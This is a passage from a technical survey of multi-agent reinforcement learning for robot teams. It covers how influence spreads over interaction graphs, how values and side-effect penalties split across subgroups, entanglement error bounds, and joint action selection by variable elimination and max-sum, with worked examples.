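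Influence travels along the graph. Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let neighbours' actions as well as their states affect an agent, and they prove that influence then spreads by at most one link per time step. If one agent occupies each cell, the number of agents within reach grows as follows:

| Steps | Agents in a long row | Agents on a square grid |
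|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 13 |
| 3 | 7 | 25 |
| 5 | 11 | 61 |
| 10 | 21 | 221 |

The values in the grid column are 2k² + 2k + 1, where k is the number of steps. Even if each penalty term involves only one agent, its expected value five steps ahead may depend on what 61 agents do now. Value groups can therefore be large even when reward groups are small.

Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Locality of Interaction in Factored Dec-POMDPs*, show how quickly the subgroups can grow. Three firefighters protect four houses in a row. Each can fight the fire at either of two adjacent houses, and fire spreads between neighbouring houses. The reward has one term per house, and each term involves one or two firefighters. One step before the last decision, two of the four value terms involve all three firefighters. One step earlier, the term for the first house does too.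 Their method still uses the small groups at the last step, because that step takes most of the computing time. In a preliminary experiment, the method was about a hundred times faster.

This looser model also fails if a central controller stops every robot as soon as one corridor is blocked. Every robot is then a neighbour of every other, so the graph no longer limits which robots can affect each other.

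### How influence fades

An influence that arrives may be too weak to matter. Qu and colleagues show that the effect of distant agents on an agent's long-run value shrinks exponentially with distance. If two situations are identical for all agents within κ links of agent i, agent i's Q-values in the two situations differ by at most

c × ρ^(κ+1)

where ρ is no larger than the discount factor γ. For rewards between 0 and r̄, *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) gives c = r̄/(1 − γ) and ρ = γ. The argument is short if each agent acts only on its own state. A difference more than κ links away takes at least κ + 1 steps to reach agent i, and the discounted rewards from then on add up to at most r̄γ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ).

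This guarantee can be weak. With a penalty of at most 5 and γ = 0.95, c is 100, and a planner that ignores everything more than five links away could be wrong by up to 73.5. To be sure of an error below 1, it must include all agents within 89 links, or 16,021 agents on a square grid. With γ = 0.7, it needs only the 113 agents within seven links. Discounting alone therefore helps mainly when the planner gives little weight to the future.

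Influence can fade faster when agents interact weakly. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) gives a condition under which the effect of a disturbance to one agent on other agents' states shrinks exponentially with distance. Under this condition, ρ can be strictly smaller than γ, and the decay holds even without discounting. The decay also appeared in many randomly generated examples, but it may be less likely in a warehouse. In a narrow one-way loop where each robot stops when the robot ahead stops, one breakdown eventually halts the entire loop. The effect on the last robot is as large as on the first, and only discounting reduces its weight.

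Where influence fades, Qu and colleagues replace each agent's Q-function with a truncated one that ignores everything more than κ links away. The complexity of their learning algorithm depends on the largest κ-link neighbourhood. The algorithm finds a policy close to a stationary point, with an error of order ρ^(κ+1). Small changes bring no improvement at a stationary point, but a better policy may exist elsewhere.

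### Spreading rewards over the influence graph

Rashwan and colleagues use the influence graph to train each agent on its own objective. One obvious choice is the discounted sum of all rewards that the agent could have influenced by the time they occur. Optimising the agent's policy for this sum is equivalent to optimising it for the joint value, but the sum can become very large. For example, it is infinite on an infinite graph with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 if every agent influences two new agents at each step and every reward is 1.

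Their diffusion value function avoids this by dividing each reward among the agents that could have affected it:

V_D(s) = E[Σ_t Γ^(t+1) R^t], with Γ = γ A D⁻¹

R^t is the list of the agents' local rewards at time t. The matrix A has a 1 in row i and column j if agent i influences agent j, and each agent counts as influencing itself. D is a diagonal matrix whose jth diagonal entry is the number of agents that influence agent j. Multiplying by Γ once discounts a reward and divides it equally among the agents that influence its recipient. Rewards further in the future are multiplied by Γ several times, so they spread more widely.

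Suppose three robots are in a row and robot 1 incurs a local penalty of 6. If this happens at time 0, the robots' shares are 3γ, 3γ and 0. If it happens at time 1, the shares are 2.5γ², 2.5γ² and γ². Robot 3 now gets a share because its influence could have travelled two links by then. It gets this share even if it did nothing to cause the penalty, because the formula uses the graph, not what actually happened.

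The shares always add up to the full discounted penalty. In this model the joint reward is the average of the local rewards, so the average of the agents' diffusion values equals the joint value. Rashwan and colleagues call this the averaging property. It holds because each column of A D⁻¹ adds up to 1. The proof doesn't use how the agents move, so the property holds even if the graph is wrong, and it isn't evidence that influence is local. The method also doesn't produce small value groups, because each agent's diffusion value may still depend on the state of the whole system.

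In experiments with more than 30 environment configurations, the method improved average reward by up to 11% over training agents on purely local or purely global values. On a firefighting task, the average fire level was 2.64 with diffusion values, 2.71 when each agent was trained on the rewards of its direct neighbourhood, and 2.98 with a single global value. Most of the gain over the global value thus came from using neighbourhoods, and diffusion added the rest.

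Rashwan and colleagues state that their method requires a known influence graph that does not change over time. They also note that dense or global interactions weaken its guarantees, and that it gives less weight to distant rewards, which can hurt where agents must coordinate over long distances. The method does not guarantee the best joint policy.

### Further assumptions about side effects

The two 2024 studies of side effects rely on independence in the robots' tasks and on several conditions on the side effects. Some of the side-effect conditions matter for the split, and others matter only for the methods built on it.

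Both studies assume that agents cause no harm on their own, though Rustagi and Saisubramanian allow negligible harm. The split doesn't require this assumption. If robot 1 carries a shelf wide enough to block the corridor alone, the designer can add a term for robot 1, just as Nair and colleagues include each sensor's running cost. A more serious problem is that Choudhury and colleagues make the assumption only for the policies robots follow before they learn about side effects. A robot that later avoids the corridor may detour over a freshly painted floor and damage it by itself.

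The split requires small, known subgroups. Choudhury and colleagues tested teams of four to seven agents, each with its own work area, whose interaction graphs were trees in which no agent had more than three links. In a warehouse where any of ten robots may use any corridor, the threshold penalty of 5 requires a single term covering all ten, even if more than two rarely meet. The graph has to include every agent that could take part in a side effect, not just those that usually do. Choudhury and colleagues leave side effects from subgroups that change to future work.

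Neither study covers disasters. Choudhury and colleagues exclude catastrophic side effects, and Rustagi and Saisubramanian exclude those that prevent robots from completing their tasks. This is partly because both studies put the task ahead of avoiding side effects, which would be the wrong order if the harm were a fire. A catastrophe also breaks transition independence for the whole team. If two robots start a fire that closes the warehouse, every other robot's next state depends on those two.

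The assumption that the task needs no coordination is restrictive. Oliehoek and colleagues note that models with independent transitions and observations can't represent two robots carrying a chair. The corridor is a doubtful case too, since robots that leave no room for a person may well block each other. In Rustagi and Saisubramanian's model, each robot's next state is supposed to depend only on its own state and action, but that state includes shared features that other robots can change, such as shelf locations. Becker and colleagues avoid this conflict by requiring that each feature belong to only one agent or to the external part. A designer could do the same in the warehouse by assigning each shelf to the robot that carries it, as long as no two robots handle the same shelf.

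### Effects that come late, add up or last

Choudhury and colleagues also assume that side effects follow immediately from a joint action. Some delayed effects are easy to convert into immediate ones. With a discount factor of 0.95, if blocking the corridor now causes a harm of 5 exactly three steps later, the designer can apply a penalty of 0.95³ × 5, or about 4.29, at once. If the blockage is permanent and causes a harm of 5 at every step, the designer can apply a penalty of 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100 when it occurs. The groups stay the same in both cases. But the conversion works only if nothing that happens afterwards changes the harm. If robot 3 can remove the blockage, the harm depends on robot 3 as well. The designer must also record that the passage is already blocked, or blocking it again will incur a second penalty.

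Becker and colleagues handle many such cases by adding memory to an agent's local state. One extra bit can record that an event has occurred, and a counter can record how often. Suppose the floor of corridor A breaks after robots 1 and 2 have crossed it ten times in total. The penalty depends on the past, so no function of the robots' current positions and actions can express it. But if each robot counts its own crossings up to ten, the penalty becomes an ordinary pair term on the two counters. Each counter changes only when its robot crosses, so transition independence still holds.

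The repair makes the tables larger. If each robot has 20 states and five actions, the counters multiply its number of states by 11, so the table for the pair grows from 10,000 entries to 1,210,000.

With more robots, the group size depends on the form of the penalty, as it does for robots in the corridor at the same moment. A penalty proportional to the square of the total number of crossings needs no terms for groups larger than two. But if ten robots use the corridor and the floor breaks at the tenth crossing, the penalty needs a term that covers all ten. In that case the counters make the penalty immediate but do not keep the groups small.

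A single variable for the total damage moves the coupling from the penalty into the dynamics, because several robots change it. Sometimes there is no practical alternative. Suppose a wall cracks once robots 1 and 2 have blocked corridor A together three times. Separate counters can't track this, because each robot may have entered three times without meeting the other. Each robot would have to record when it entered, and over 20 time steps there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible records. A shared counter for the pair needs only four values.

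Such a counter violates strict transition independence, but the split can still work. The counter depends only on robots 1 and 2, so as long as it affects only the penalty in A, the long-run value of A's term involves just those two robots and the counter. If the cracked wall also slows robot 2 down, when robot 2 reaches corridor B depends on the counter and therefore on robot 1. The term for B then involves robot 1 as well as robots 2 and 3.

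The same thing happens if robot 2 reads the counter and avoids corridor A when the wall is close to cracking. Becker and colleagues rule this out by requiring that no agent make changes another can detect. But a robot meant to keep damage from accumulating usually needs to know how much there already is.

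## Checking whether long-run value splits, and by how much it fails

A group's members can react to robots outside the group, so each of Zohar and colleagues' partial Q-values may depend on the whole team, even when the penalty passes the algebraic test.

### A reward for one robot whose value depends on two

A toy example with two robots shows how this happens. Robot 1 is either at a loading station (s₁ = 1) or away from it (s₁ = 0), and the team earns 1 for every step robot 1 spends at the station. Robot 2 never moves and stands either on a switch (s₂ = 1) or beside it (s₂ = 0). The reward depends only on robot 1, so it splits trivially.

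Suppose first that, from the next step on, robot 1 is at the station exactly when robot 2 is on the switch. The long-run value is then s₁ + s₂ × γ/(1 − γ), or s₁ + 9s₂ when the discount factor γ is 0.9. This is still a sum of one term per robot, although s₂ has nine times the weight of s₁.

Now suppose that robot 1 changes places at every step if robot 2 is on the switch, and otherwise stays where it is. Its next state is the exclusive-or of the two current states, meaning that it is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. With γ = 0.9 the values are:

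| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Value if robot 1 copies | Value under exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away | Beside the switch | 0 | 0 |
| At the station | Beside the switch | 1 | 10 |
| Away | On the switch | 9 | 4.74 |
| At the station | On the switch | 10 | 5.26 |

The interaction formula from the algebraic test works on values too. For copying it gives 10 − 1 − 9 + 0 = 0. For the exclusive-or it gives

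V(1, 1) − V(1, 0) − V(0, 1) + V(0, 0) = −2γ/(1 − γ²)

which is about −9.5. Starting at the station is worth 10 to the team if robot 2 is beside the switch, but only about 0.5 if robot 2 is on it. No sum of single-robot terms can express this, and any such sum must be wrong by at least 9.47/4, or about 2.4, in one of the four states.

Overlapping groups cause a separate problem when the agents look for the best joint action. Suppose robot 2 belongs to the groups for corridors A and B. The penalty in A is 0 if robot 2 waits at the east end and 5 if it waits at the west end, and the penalties in B are reversed. Each group can reduce its own penalty to 0, but the lowest possible total is 5 because robot 2 can't be at both ends. If each group learns an optimal value as though its members served that group alone, the sum of those values will be too optimistic. This problem doesn't arise under a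 fixed policy, because all the terms are calculated for the same behaviour.

### Transition probabilities that are sums

Ding and colleagues give a condition under which the Q-value splits over the links of a graph. Both the reward and the transition probabilities must be sums over those links:

r(s, a) = Σ_(i,j) r_ij(s, a_i, a_j)

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_(i,j) P_ij(s′ | s, a_i, a_j)

The proof takes one line. Let V be any function that assigns a value to each next state. The Q-value is the reward plus γ times the expected value of V, so substituting the two sums and collecting the terms for each link gives

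Q_ij(s, a_i, a_j) = r_ij(s, a_i, a_j) + γ Σ_s′ P_ij(s′ | s, a_i, a_j) V(s′)

V can be the value function of any policy, including the optimal one, so the optimal Q-function also splits. Each term depends on the full state but only on its own subgroup's actions.

Even robots that move independently usually fail the condition on the transitions, because the probability of a joint next state is then a product of single-robot probabilities, and a product is generally not a sum over pairs. For example, suppose three robots are in a row, with links 1–2 and 2–3, and every robot that chooses to enter is inside one step later. The probability that all three are inside is 1 if all three choose to enter and 0 otherwise. This function has a third-order interaction, so no sum of pair terms equals it.

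Yet Nair and colleagues' result on locality of interaction shows that the long-run corridor penalties of such robots do split if each robot acts only on its own observations. This is compatible with Ding and colleagues' condition because that condition covers every possible V, including one that is non-zero only when all three robots are in the corridor. A penalty made of pair terms never produces such a V under these policies. But the condition is also necessary if the split has to hold for every V. Setting V to 0 shows that the reward must split, and setting V to 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere shows that the probability of reaching that state must split.

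Some systems do meet the condition. Suppose the only moving part is a shared lift, which follows a command from one randomly chosen robot at each step. The probability of each next position is then an average over the robots, with one term per robot. Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, prove that transitions must have roughly this form in a related class of games. Their condition is stricter than Ding and colleagues' because every player's own Q-function must be a sum of terms that each pair the player with one neighbour. With more than two players, only those linked to all others may then influence the next state. Only the middle robot qualifies in a row of three, and no action could affect the next state in a row of four because no robot is linked to all the others. Park and colleagues call the structure fragile,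 but researchers still use it for competitive games. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) relies on such transitions to write each player's Q-function as a sum of pair terms under any policy, over a fixed number of steps.

If each term may involve only one agent's action, the condition describes the decomposable games of Dou, Kuba and Yang (2022), in *Understanding Value Decomposition Algorithms in Deep Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The lift is an example, provided the reward also has one term per robot. Dou and colleagues study fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a Q-function to observed rewards plus the estimated value of the next state. They prove that it leads to an optimal Q-function in a decomposable game, because each update turns a sum of single-agent terms into another such sum. In other games an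 update can create interactions, and the method must then project each new estimate back onto the set of such sums. Dou and colleagues show that it can still converge to the optimum. But each projected estimate is still a sum of single-agent terms, so the method can recover the true Q-function only if that function has no interactions.

Splitting a reward by objective is much easier than splitting it by agent. Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues (2024) do both in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation*, for agents that adjust video streams on a wireless network. Their reward is a weighted sum of scores for packet delivery, delay and data rate, so linearity alone gives each objective its own Q-value. They split by agent using the definition of a decomposable game, which includes the condition on transitions.

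### Separable and entangled dynamics

Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, look for a condition that also allows independent movement. They fix the team's policy and assume that the reward has one term per agent. They then ask when the joint Q-value is a sum of terms that each depend only on one agent's own state and action. Let x₁ stand for robot 1's state and action together, and x₂ for robot 2's. The dynamics are separable if

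P(x₁′, x₂′ | x₁, x₂) = Σ_j w_j × P₁^(j)(x₁′ | x₁) × P₂^(j)(x₂′ | x₂), with Σ_j w_j = 1

Each product in this sum describes two robots that move and act independently. Separable dynamics are therefore a weighted sum of independent systems, and all other dynamics are called entangled. The term comes from quantum physics, where a very similar formula defines the separable states of two particles.

Agents can be coupled without being entangled. In an example from Chen and Peng, a ride-hailing platform gives each incoming order to one of two drivers at random. The drivers' actions depend on each other completely, since exactly one driver takes the order. But the dynamics are an equal-weight average of two cases, "driver 1 works, driver 2 idles" and "driver 1 idles, driver 2 works", and in both cases each driver's next state depends only on that driver. The same is true of two robots if a coin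 flip decides at each step which of them may enter the corridor.

The proof that separable dynamics are sufficient follows one robot's reward through time. Take a reward r₁ that depends only on x₁, and consider its expected value one step ahead. In component j of the sum, this is an average over the next states and actions of both robots. Robot 2's probabilities add up to 1 whatever x₂ is, so they drop out and leave a function of x₁ alone. The weighted sum over all components is then also a function of x₁ alone. This function can take the place of r₁ in the same calculation, so the expected reward two steps ahead depends only on x₁ too, and likewise for every later step. Discounting and adding up gives robot 1's term:

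Q₁ = r₁ + γP₁r₁ + γ²P₁²r₁ + …, where P₁ = Σ_j w_j P₁^(j)

Robot 2's term follows in the same way, and the joint Q-value is Q₁ + Q₂. Robot 1 would get the same P₁ if it estimated it from its own records and ignored robot 2. In a separable system, each robot can therefore learn its exact term from its own states, actions and rewards.

The weights w_j may be negative, unlike in quantum physics. Chen and Peng give an example with two agents whose states are 0 or 1. If both are 1 now, exactly one of them will be 1 in the next step. Otherwise, both will be 0 or both will be 1, with equal probability. No mixture with only positive weights produces this behaviour, but one with a negative weight does. The agents' next states are strongly correlated, although each agent on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

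More simply, the dynamics are separable exactly when the probabilities of each agent's next state and action, considered separately from the other agents', depend only on that agent's current state and action. Strict turn-taking meets this condition because a robot that has just entered will wait next. A dispatcher who always sends the robot nearest to the corridor violates it because whether robot 1 enters depends on where robot 2 is. Both versions of the toy example also violate it because robot 1's next state depends on robot 2.

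### What "for any reward" means

The value in the copying example is additive even though the dynamics are entangled. This doesn't contradict Chen and Peng's second theorem, which says that the dynamics must be separable if γ is above 0 and the Q-value splits for every pair of rewards r₁ and r₂. Under entangled dynamics, the value can still split for some rewards. For instance, if all rewards are 0, the value is 0 under any dynamics.

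The theorem also requires each robot's term to depend only on that robot's own reward. In the copying example, the value is s₁ + 9s₂. The 9s₂ belongs in robot 2's term, but it comes entirely from robot 1's reward, so robot 2 could not learn it from its own rewards, which are always 0. Chen and Peng construct a similar case, in which one agent's next state depends on the other's current state. In that case, the value is additive for every pair of rewards, but only if a term may use both rewards.

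One step of the proof shows why this restriction matters. Suppose robot 2's future reward depends on robot 1's state, and robot 1's own reward is 0. Robot 1's term must then account for that dependence. Reversing the sign of robot 2's reward reverses the dependence, but robot 1's reward is still 0, so its term can't change. The same term would have to be correct in both cases, which is impossible.

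The toy example illustrates only additivity. Chen and Peng's results do not directly apply to it, because they assume that the system's states occur with the same long-run frequencies wherever it starts. In the toy example, robot 2 never moves, so these frequencies depend on the starting state.

### How large the error can be

Real teams are rarely separable, so Chen and Peng measure how far they are from it. The Markov entanglement E is the distance from the actual dynamics to the nearest separable dynamics. One option is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, taken at the state and action where it is greatest. If r̄₁ and r̄₂ are the largest absolute rewards of the two robots, and each robot learns its term from its own records, the error of the sum is at most

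4γE(r̄₁ + r̄₂)/(1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because rewards add up over time, and the other because the model's mistakes about where the robots will be also add up. The 4 comes from two equal sources of error. The separable model differs from the real dynamics, and what each robot learns from its own records differs from the separable model.

With γ = 0.9, E = 0.01 and r̄₁ + r̄₂ = 2, the bound is 4 × 0.9 × 0.01 × 2/0.01 = 7.2. The largest possible value is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so the bound allows an error of more than a third of that value when the transition probabilities deviate by one percentage point. It guarantees an error below 1 only if E is below about 0.0014. The bound is uninformative when E is above about 0.056, because the true value and the estimate both lie between −20 and 20 and can't differ by more than 40. With γ = 0.5 and the same entanglement, the bound is 0.16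 and the largest possible value is 4.

A finer version gives each robot its own entanglement E_i, which measures how well a model that ignores the other robots can predict robot i's next state and action. The term E(r̄₁ + r̄₂) then becomes E₁r̄₁ + E₂r̄₂, so entanglement matters less for a robot with small rewards. For larger teams, the sum runs over all agents.

Worst-case entanglement can be high even when agents rarely interact. Suppose robot 1 drives on unless robot 2 is in the way, which happens 1% of the time. A prediction that ignores robot 2 must be off by at least 0.5 either when robot 1 drives on or when it stops, so the worst-case entanglement is 0.5 and the bound is useless. Chen and Peng therefore also weight each situation by how often it occurs. Always predicting "drives on" then gives an entanglement of at most 0.01, and the same formula limits the average error instead of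 the largest one. This is reasonable for estimating a taxi company's revenue but risky for side effects, because the rare moments when two robots meet may be when they do harm, and a small average error allows a large error in those moments.

### Many agents under a priority rule

The bound is easier to evaluate if each agent's movement depends only on its own state and action. Entanglement then comes entirely from the policy, and it is at most the average difference between the agent's actual action probabilities and those of the best rule that uses only its own state. The robots of Choudhury and colleagues are an example.

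Chen and Peng apply the result to restless bandits, a standard model of N identical agents of which exactly M are active at each step. An index policy gives each state a priority and activates the agents with the highest priorities, breaking ties at random. They prove that each agent's entanglement is at most C/√N, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on N. Adding this up over N agents gives an average error of at most

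4Cγ√N r_max/(1 − γ)²

where r_max is the largest absolute reward of one agent. The total value usually grows in proportion to N, so the relative error shrinks. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 makes the bound 10 times larger, while the value grows about 100 times.

This happens because the random movements of many agents largely cancel out. In a large team, the share of agents in each state stays close to a fixed mix, with fluctuations of order 1/√N. Whether the policy activates a given agent then depends almost entirely on that agent's own state. The proof requires that the mix approach the same fixed point from any start, and that at this point, in at least one state, the policy activates some agents but not others.

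Chen and Peng use this result to explain why sums of single-agent values have worked well on the ride-hailing platforms DiDi and Lyft and in a behavioural health programme in Kenya. The result gives little reason to expect the same for a few robots in a narrow corridor, because the constant C may be large, a team of four is far from the limit, and each robot reacts to one particular robot instead of the average of thousands.

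### Estimating entanglement from a simulation

A designer can estimate entanglement without going through all joint states. If the agents move independently, it is enough to simulate the policy for T steps and solve

E_i ≈ min over π′ of (1/2T) Σ_t Σ_a |π(a | s^t) − π′(a | s_i^t)|

Here π(a | s^t) is the probability that agent i takes action a when the team is in state s^t, and π′ is a rule that uses only agent i's own state. Suppose robot 1 reaches the corridor twice. Under the policy, it enters with probability 0.8 the first time and 0.6 the second, because robot 2 is closer then. The best local rule uses 0.7 both times, which differs from the policy's probability by 0.1 each time, so the estimate is 0.1. If the agents also affect one another's movement, the designer has to compare one-step transition probabilities as well. In both cases the minimisation is a convex problem, which standard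 software solves efficiently.

Chen and Peng tested this on a benchmark in which each agent moves around a ring of four states, with rewards of −1, 0, 0 and 1. One fifth of the agents are active at each step, and γ is 0.5. With 1,800 agents, the team has 4¹⁸⁰⁰ joint states. For each team size N, they simulated 6N steps and used the last 5N to estimate entanglement and learn the single-agent Q-values. They compared the sum of these Q-values with Q-values from repeated simulations of the whole team.

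The estimated entanglement fell as 1/√N and the error grew as √N, as the theory predicts. The relative error never exceeded 3%. With 900 agents, the entanglement estimate settled in fewer than N steps and the error within 3N steps, and the computation needed only one processor. These results strongly support the method for large teams of identical agents, but the discount factor γ makes the task fairly easy. The factor 4γ/(1 − γ)² in the bound is 8 at γ = 0.5 and 360 at γ = 0.9.

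The test is conservative, because low entanglement guarantees a small error but high entanglement may not cause a large one. The guarantee applies to the actual entanglement, which a short simulation can underestimate. If an agent visits one of its states only once, a local rule can match the policy there perfectly, so the estimate for that state is 0. The benchmark avoids this problem because each agent has only four states. A robot with thousands of states would need a much longer simulation.

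### When the reward does not split either

Everything so far in Chen and Peng's theory assumes one reward term per agent, which the corridor penalty does not allow. In an extension they define a reward entanglement e, the smallest average error that any sum of single-agent rewards can achieve. The average error of the Q-value is then at most

e/(1 − γ) + 4γ(E₁r̄₁ + E₂r̄₂)/(1 − γ)²

where r̄₁ and r̄₂ now refer to the rewards in the best-fitting sum. The agents learn this sum from data by least squares.

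Suppose two robots each enter the corridor at random half the time, independently of each other, with the usual penalty of 5 if both enter. The dynamics are separable, so E₁ and E₂ are 0, but e is 1.25. With γ = 0.9 the bound is 12.5, which equals the average long-run penalty. The least-squares fit gives −1.25 if nobody enters, 1.25 if one robot enters and 3.75 if both do. The fit gets the average penalty right, so later errors cancel out and the actual long-run error is only 1.25. But it is wrong by 1.25 in every case, and it assigns each robot a penalty of 2.5 for entering even when the corridor is empty.

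Chen and Peng expect the extension to be most useful when both kinds of entanglement are low. They also cite a result that, in restless bandits with a joint reward, the Whittle index may achieve only 1/N of the best total, even though this priority rule is close to optimal for large teams with separate rewards.

A designer can avoid the reward error by treating robots 1 and 2 as a single agent, so that the corridor penalty becomes that agent's own reward. The sufficiency proof also holds for such groups, even if they overlap. The expected penalty in corridor A depends only on robots 1 and 2 at every later step if the probabilities of their next states and actions depend only on the pair's current states and actions. This condition lets the two robots coordinate with each other in any way, but it rules out robot 2 giving way to robot 3 in corridor B. Grouping also requires more data, because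 with 20 states and five actions per robot, as before, the designer has to estimate transitions for 10,000 combinations per pair instead of 100 per robot.

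## Choosing a joint action from subgroup terms

Once the subgroup terms are known, the robots still have to find the joint action with the best total. Listing every joint action would lose the advantage of the small tables. If every term is known for the current state, the robots can avoid this by handling one robot at a time.

### Eliminating one agent at a time

Ding and colleagues give an example with three agents in a line. Agents 1 and 2 share a term, and so do agents 2 and 3. Each linked pair earns 1 if both agents choose action 0 and 0.6 if both choose action 1. It earns nothing if they differ. In the warehouse, action 0 could be keeping left and action 1 keeping right. Neighbours pass each other smoothly only if they keep to the same side, and the left side has more room.

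Guestrin and colleagues solve such problems with variable elimination. Agent 3 appears in only one term, so its best action depends only on agent 2's action. It finds its best reply to each of agent 2's actions and passes the resulting values to agent 2. Agent 2 adds these values to the term it shares with agent 1, then finds its own best reply to each of agent 1's actions. For example, if agent 1 chooses 1, agent 2 picks 1, because choosing 0 gives 0 + 1 = 1 and choosing 1 gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

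| Agent eliminated | If its neighbour chooses | Best reply | Value passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a₂ = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | a₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | a₁ = 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | a₁ = 1 | 1 | 1.2 |

Agent 1 compares 2 with 1.2 and chooses action 0. The agents then read their replies in reverse order. Agent 2 replies to 0 with 0, and so does agent 3. The result is (0, 0, 0), with a total of 2. For penalties, the agents keep the smallest value at each step instead of the largest.

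With so few agents and actions, elimination is no faster than listing the eight joint actions. But for the earlier row of ten robots with five actions each, it examines only 230 combinations, 25 for each of the first nine robots and 5 for the last.

If the agents instead improve their actions one at a time, they can get stuck at a joint action that isn't the best. At (1, 1, 1), the total is 1.2. It falls to 0.6 if agent 1 or agent 3 switches alone, and to 0 if agent 2 does. Two agents switching together can reach at most 1, so all three have to switch at once to reach 2. A joint action that no agent can improve by switching alone is called a Nash equilibrium, and a team may have several, some much worse than others.

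### Why the shape of the graph matters

Eliminating an agent can create new links. In the four-agent ring of Guestrin and colleagues, agent 4 shares terms with agents 2 and 3, so its best reply depends on both of their actions. The table it passes on therefore links agents 2 and 3, which were not linked before. An agent being eliminated must consider every combination of its own actions with those of all its current neighbours, so computation grows exponentially with the size of the largest group made up of an eliminated agent and its neighbours.

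The table below gives the number of combinations that elimination examines for ten robots with five actions each.

| Interaction graph | Combinations examined |
|---|---|
| Pairs in a row | 230 |
| Star, centre robot eliminated last | 230 |
| Pairs in a ring | 1,030 |
| Overlapping triples in a row (1–2–3, 2–3–4, …) | 1,030 |
| Star, centre robot eliminated first | 12,207,030 |
| All pairs | 12,207,030 |

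Linking every pair of agents takes little storage, but elimination then examines more combinations than the 9,765,625 joint actions in a plain list. Elimination is no harder on a row of triples than on a ring of pairs. The view in *Action-Graph Policies* that groups larger than pairs require too much computation therefore holds only for some graphs. The three-way term that a threshold penalty requires in a shared corridor may add less computation than extra pair links between distant robots.

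The two rows for the star show that the elimination order also matters. If the centre robot is eliminated first, its nine neighbours become linked to one another. Kok and Vlassis (2006) point out in *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation* that any order gives the optimal joint action and only the computing time changes. Finding the best order is NP-complete, but eliminating the agent with the fewest neighbours first usually works well.

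A single loop adds little computation. *PairVDN* (Buzzard, 2025) solves a ring exactly by fixing agent 1's action, solving the remaining line, and repeating this for each of agent 1's actions. With n agents and |A| actions each, the time grows as n|A|³, compared with n|A|² for a line.

Elimination needs much more time and memory on graphs with many loops. Kok and Vlassis tested random graphs of 15 agents. With five actions per agent and an average of about five links each, elimination took 23.8 seconds. With ten actions, it ran out of memory on 466 of the 700 graphs in which agents had more than four links on average. Today's computers are faster than those of 2006, but a few extra agents in a dense graph would cancel this out. Robots also have to choose again at every time step, so even a few seconds may be too long.

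### Passing messages

Max-sum, also called max-plus, avoids the large tables because its messages never involve more than one agent's actions. Agent i sends its neighbour j one number for each action that j could take:

μ_ij(a_j) = max over a_i of [f_i(a_i) + f_ij(a_i, a_j) + Σ_k μ_ki(a_i)]

Here f_i is agent i's own term, f_ij is the term it shares with j, and k runs over i's other neighbours. For each of j's actions, the message gives an estimate of the best total achievable by i and the agents whose messages reach j through i.

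In the line example, agents 1 and 3 each send agent 2 the values 1 for action 0 and 0.6 for action 1. Agent 2 adds these to get 2 for action 0 and 1.2 for action 1, so it chooses action 0. It sends these totals to both neighbours, who also choose action 0. On any graph without loops, the messages settle on the exact values. According to Rogers, Farinelli and colleagues (2010), in *Bounded Approximate Decentralised Coordination via the Max-Sum Algorithm*, this takes time equal to twice the depth of the tree. Their version of the algorithm also handles terms that involve more than two agents.

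Agents with exact values can still choose a bad joint action when two joint actions are equally good. Suppose two robots each gain 2 by entering the corridor, with the usual penalty of 5 if both enter. The best total is 2, whichever robot enters, so each robot computes a value of 2 both for entering and for waiting. If both break the tie by entering, they block the corridor and the total is 4 − 5 = −1. Kok and Vlassis avoid this by having the agents announce their choices in a fixed order.

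Loops cause a more serious problem. Suppose agents 1 and 3 in the line example also share a term with the same payoffs, so that the best total is 3. Each agent's message travels round the loop and feeds into the messages it receives, so the agents count the same payoffs repeatedly. The messages for action 0 rise without limit, from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4. Agents usually subtract the average from each message to prevent this growth, and in this example they then choose correctly. In other graphs the messages keep fluctuating, and the agents may switch back and forth between good and bad joint actions.

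There are several partial remedies. Kok and Vlassis have the agents check the true total from time to time and keep the best joint action found so far. With this addition, max-sum found near-optimal joint actions on all their test sets. For the graphs on which elimination took 23.8 seconds, 100 rounds of messages took about 10 milliseconds. Another remedy is damping, in which an agent sends a weighted average of its previous message and the new one. Cohen and Zivan (2017), in *Max-sum Revisited; The Real Power of Damping*, note that the studies that first proposed max-sum for this kind of problem did not mention damping. Damping often stops the fluctuations, but *Convex Combination Belief Propagation Algorithms* (2021) gives an example in which damped messages never settle.

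Rogers and colleagues instead remove the loops. They calculate how much each link could affect the total, cut the weakest links until a tree remains, and solve the tree exactly. They can then bound how far the solution falls short of the optimum. For example, if four corridors connect four robots in a ring and the penalty in one corridor never exceeds 1, ignoring that corridor makes the total at most 1 worse than the optimum. In tests on graph colouring, where neighbours should choose different colours, the solutions typically reached 95% of the optimum. The guarantee was weaker, typically that the optimum was at most 1.23 times as good as the solution found. For side effects, the guarantee is useful only if the remaining links include every corridor where a blockage does serious harm.

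### Distributed constraint optimisation

Choosing a joint action from known terms is a distributed constraint optimisation problem (DCOP). A DCOP consists of agents, the variables they control, a finite set of values for each variable, and cost functions that each depend on a few variables. The agents try to minimise the total cost by exchanging messages with their neighbours. For the robots, the variables are actions and the cost functions are subgroup terms. The survey *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (2016) also covers versions with changing environments, uncertainty and agents that do not cooperate.

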